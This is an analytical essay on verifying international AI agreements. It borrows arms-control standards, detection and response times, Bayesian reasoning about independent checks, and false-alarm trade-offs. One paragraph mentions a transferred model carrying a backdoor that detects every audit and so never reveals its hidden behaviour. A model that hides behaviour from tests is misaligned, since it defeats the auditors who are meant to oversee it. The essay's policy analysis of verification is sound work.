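The best-known American definition of effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union over the 1987 INF Treaty banning land-based medium-range missiles. Nitze told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition for START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. He added that verifiers should also be able to detect patterns of marginal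 violations that posed no immediate risk, according to *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005).

The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations had used nearly the same test but called it "adequate" verification. According to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, they considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect militarily significant cheating in time for an effective response. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said this put a cheater in a "double bind", because cheating could go unnoticed only on a scale too small to bring a military advantage.

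Brown had to apply the test in April 1979, after the United States lost its missile-monitoring stations in Iran. The New York Times reported his estimate that regaining enough capability to verify SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range weapons, would take about a year. He suggested that the gap would not be decisive. According to *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, a major weapons programme took at least ten years from research to deployment. A one-year gap in monitoring would therefore still leave plenty of warning.

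The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, the first head of its arms control agency, still required timely detection but also wanted treaties that left less room for ambiguity. The change therefore mostly concerned small or unclear violations, which supporters of the older standard had been willing to tolerate.

Timely detection is of little use without a response. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and American officials became aware of a Russian violation after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) describes how they raised the violation at several meetings, Russia denied everything, and by February 2017 the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy the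 forbidden missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Verification had failed by Nitze's definition because Russia still got the missile.

### A quantity and a deadline

IAEA nuclear inspectors use a quantity and a time limit. The quantity, called a significant quantity, is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for processing losses. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the values, including the 8 kilograms of plutonium mentioned earlier.

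The time limit is the detection time, the longest that inspectors should take to notice that such an amount is missing. It should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the deliberately cautious assumptions behind this, which are that the state has already built the facilities it needs, tested the process and made the non-nuclear parts. If the remaining work took three weeks, an inspector who weighed the plutonium once a year would usually be too late.

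The IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. It also gives more weight to the quantity than to the time limit when it evaluates its own work, according to the Washington research institute FDD (2017).

A fixed quantity is easier to apply than "militarily significant", but it ignores what a state already has. Discussing a proposed ban on making bomb material, Ford (2009) argues in *FMCT Verification* that if China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, secretly making material for another 30 wouldn't entirely upset the strategic balance. For a country with none, enough material for one or two bombs would matter a great deal.

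### Why critics called the standard political

People who agreed on the evidence could still disagree about whether a violation was significant. SIPRI traces this to a dispute about nuclear strategy. Those who thought a country was safe as long as it could retaliate would tolerate quite large changes in the nuclear balance. Others thought even a small advantage could be used for coercion, so they wanted verification to catch small violations too.

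One proposal would have counted a ban on making bomb material as adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production of more than 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. But 1% of the stockpile each year was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, so the standard was less strict than it sounds. Brown said that a president who accepted it would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times.

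Opponents of a treaty could also use verification as an excuse. SIPRI cites an analysis which found that many of the Reagan officials who planned to call a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable were against any such ban. In 2009 Ford described accusations from both sides after the Obama administration dropped its predecessor's view that a ban on making bomb material could not be effectively verified. Hawks expected the new administration to call whatever it negotiated "effective", while arms control supporters thought the previous administration's view had been political from the start.

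Some critics thought the older standard was too lax. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that it had not deterred Soviet violations and that these were often militarily significant. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* pointed out that SALT II allowed a new missile to be at most 5% larger than an existing one, although the United States reportedly knew the size of existing missiles only to within about 10%. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms treaties for the Senate, was less worried. He thought that even a clear-cut violation, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

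The choice of threshold will be political for AI too. But governments can at least make it before they know whom it will embarrass.

### Applying the test to AI

When planning verification, The Foreign Service Journal (2009) recommends asking early on how easy the forbidden items are to hide and how great a threat they pose. For a transfer of AI, the parties would have to name the smallest retention that matters, the time before it pays off, the time needed to detect it, and the time needed to respond. Verification is effective if

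detection time + response time < payoff time.

Two of the three times count from the start of the violation, and the response time counts from when the verifier detects it. The response might be seizing a cluster or letting rival states resume their own development. Governments have not agreed on any of these times for AI, so the figures below are only illustrations.

Keeping a single drive may be enough to retain a copy that matters. If the holder already has chips and wants to attack computer networks, the copy could be useful within days. The verifier may never detect it, so the copy fails the test however quickly governments would respond. The result is better if the holder needs a year of secret work to gain anything, because the custodian's newer models could overtake the copy first, unless development is paused.

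For a hidden cluster, the threshold depends on what the parties fear. Suppose they decide that an undeclared training run of 10²⁶ operations would matter. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed would need about 9.5 months for it. If governments need two months to respond, the verifier has 7.5 months to find the site. With a 10% chance of finding it each month, the chance of finding it in time is

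1 − 0.9^7.5 ≈ 55%.

If the owner has a secret method that cuts the compute needed to a third, the run takes just over three months and the chance falls to about 12%. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish the original run in 29 days, before anyone had responded. The verifier would have to find a site that large while it was still being built, or notice earlier that the chips were missing.

The custodian has some control over when the old owner can benefit from a backdoor in the model, because the old owner gains little until the custodian relies on the model for something important. The custodian can isolate the model for three months while auditors examine it, and can switch it off within minutes if they find hidden behaviour. But the delay helps only if the audit can find the backdoor, and a model that detects every test may never reveal it.

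### When several checks find nothing

So far the test treats detection as a matter of time, but a check may also miss the violation completely. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance of cheating and runs four checks, each of which catches half of all cheaters. If the checks are independent, a cheater escapes all four with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. When all four find nothing, the chance of cheating falls to

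(0.2 × 0.0625) / (0.2 × 0.0625 + 0.8) ≈ 1.5%.

The Mershon Center paper used the same multiplication to defend SALT II. To escape detection, a new Soviet weapon would have to go unnoticed through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only an even chance of noticing it at each stage, the weapon would have about a 6% chance of getting through all four. But the United States used the same satellites to watch several of these stages, so a country that had learned to hide one stage from them could probably hide another.

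Shared weaknesses make a large difference. If 30% of cheaters escape all four checks, finding nothing lowers the chance of cheating only to

(0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8) ≈ 7%.

This could happen if nearly three cheaters in ten knew a trick that defeated every check. Adding two checks that the same trick also defeats would leave the figure at about 7%, whereas six fully independent checks would lower it to 0.4%.

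Whether 7% is low enough depends on what each side stands to lose. A government that simply weighs expected gains and losses should accept a deal if

loss from being cheated / gain from an honest deal < (1 − *p*) / *p*,

where *p* is the remaining chance of cheating. At 1.5% the loss can be about 64 times the gain, and at 7% only about 13 times. A government that thinks being cheated would be 50 times as bad as an honest deal would be good should therefore accept in one case and refuse in the other. SIPRI warns that nobody can really measure the main benefits of arms control, such as a lower risk of war. The ratio is still useful for showing how much depends on whether the checks are independent.

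### Six layers, but how independent?

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for AI agreements and call them largely independent. Three use the hardware described earlier: built-in chip features, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

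The claim is fairly convincing for secret training at a declared data centre. Extracting a chip's secret key doesn't change a power meter's readings or stop an engineer from reporting the training. Even there, the taps and sensors share weaknesses. The operator has to let the verifier install both, and the verifier needs secure computers to analyse what they record.

The claim is weaker for an undeclared cluster of older chips, because none of the three hardware layers covers it. The chips have no trustworthy built-in features, and nobody can attach a tap or a sensor to a machine they haven't found.

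The other layers overlap as well. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie. The potential whistleblowers and the interviewees are often the same people. Intelligence agencies are more independent of the other layers because they can also intercept messages and break into computers, but their human sources may come from the same staff. If a hidden cluster in effect faces only two independent checks, each of which catches half of cheaters, finding nothing lowers a 20% suspicion to about 6%. Six such checks would lower it to 0.4%.

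Baker and colleagues designed the six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they don't claim that the layers would reveal a copy of a model stored on a drive in a safe or running on a few servers.

Some of the six layers are also not ready. Cheaters could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers solve a long list of technical problems, whereas the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. Verifying a transfer in the next year or two would therefore depend mainly on informants, interviews and spies, and a small group of loyal staff might defeat all three.

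Baker and colleagues recommend having teams of experts try to defeat the proposed systems. For a transfer, each team should attack all the layers at once, because testing them separately can't show the verifier how often a cheater would get past all of them.

### The cost of false alarms

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of the four independent checks wrongly flags an honest party 5% of the time. The verifier could accuse the party after one alarm or wait for two.

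| Rule | Cheaters accused | Honest parties accused | Chance that an accused party is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm is enough | 94% | 19% | 56% |
| Two alarms needed | 69% | 1.4% | 92% |

With the one-alarm rule, almost half of all accusations would be false. If the verifier repeated the checks every year, an honest party would have a 64% chance of at least one false accusation within five years. Waiting for a second alarm would prevent most false accusations, but nearly a third of cheaters would then escape. A party that avoided accusation would still have about a 7% chance of being a cheater. A sensible compromise would be to inspect more closely after one alarm and impose penalties only with more evidence.

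In the 1980s, the United States falsely accused the Soviet Union of violating a treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the shock waves, but their estimates were too high because they corrected too little for the difference in geology between the Soviet and American test sites. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that in 1987 six government bodies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. President Reagan sided with those who thought it had.

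The first President Bush dropped the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site. Hafemeister believes the 1987 decision was partly meant to reduce the pressure for a complete test ban. The AI equivalent might be a verifier that assumes chips run more efficiently than they do, and so would find unexplained compute at every honest data centre.

According to SIPRI, clearing up a false accusation doesn't remove all the suspicion where distrust is already high. SIPRI also describes an experiment in which students acting as supervisors could closely watch one worker but not the other. Although both workers produced the same amount, the supervisors tended to trust the closely watched one less, since he might have been working only because someone was watching. Constant inspection could have a similar effect on two governments.

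### Is one missed copy too many?

People who insist on strict completeness can point to Ford's argument that once every other country has given up its nuclear weapons, keeping even one bomb is militarily significant. If every state had handed over its frontier AI and stopped development, one retained copy might give its holder a comparable advantage. Supporters of strict completeness can also argue that a government that ignores small violations may find it hard to insist credibly on compliance over large ones.

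Nobody can meet this standard for model weights, so insisting on it would rule out any deal. Whether an imperfect transfer is good enough depends on the alternative. If every state would otherwise keep all its models and go on building better ones, the imperfect transfer may still be safer.

Others would worry only about significant violations, as arms controllers usually have. In early 1990 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had supplied three allies with 72 undeclared missiles of a type covered by the INF Treaty. It found out only because one of them, East Germany, announced that it was destroying its missiles. The Soviet Union was by then well into eliminating its own missiles under the treaty, and by 1991 it had destroyed 1,846. According to Hafemeister, the American government kept pressing for the destruction of the remaining undeclared missiles but didn't let the dispute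 delay START.

This approach suits chips better than weights. A larger hidden cluster is more useful but also easier to find, so anyone hiding one faces Brown's double bind. Someone hiding a copy of the weights does not, because a drive holding the world's best model is no easier to find than one holding an obsolete model.

A third group would rely more on motives and penalties. If success would bring a cheater a gain *G*, and getting caught would cost it *L*, cheating doesn't pay when the chance of detection is greater than

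*G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss from getting caught is twice the gain from success, a detection chance above one in three is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%. Analysts of nuclear test bans have disagreed over a similar range. SIPRI reports that a cautious verifier might want a 90% chance of detecting a secret test, while a 30% chance might be enough to deter a potential cheater.

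Penalties alone would probably not deter someone from hiding a drive that holds a copy of a model. If the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain, and governments may not be willing to impose that on a powerful state. Reducing the gain would be more practical, either by controlling the chips that a copy needs or by keeping the custodian's models well ahead. A hidden copy would also remain after a change of government, and the new government can have different motives.

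An agreement might be worthwhile even if it fails Nitze's test. In 2009, the Foreign Service Journal advised the US government to say openly if effective verification was unattainable, and then to decide whether the agreement was still in its interest. That would be better than calling weak checks effective, because a government that knows about the weakness can prepare for cheating.

### How long preparation would take

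Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, even under pessimistic assumptions. But verifying rules on what data centres compute would first require about five years of work. In one scheme, states would have to install specialised verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse the results without revealing secrets.

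Some agreements would be harder to verify. Harack and colleagues think that after the same five years, states might be able to verify a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, but would still have limited ability to verify restrictions on AI-enabled weapons. These are expert judgements and don't include the detection rates or times that a government would need for the calculations above.

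If a transfer happened before the monitoring hardware was ready, a verifier might take years to notice secret training at a declared site, unless someone revealed it. Until the hardware was ready, the parties could switch off the chips they couldn't monitor or keep inspectors in the building.

The threshold for the smallest retention that matters could also become outdated during the preparations. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the frontier would rise by 70 points in five years, nearly three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A cluster that seemed too small to matter when negotiations began might be large enough to train a dangerous model by the end. The parties would therefore have to review the threshold at least once a year and agree in advance on who could lower it.
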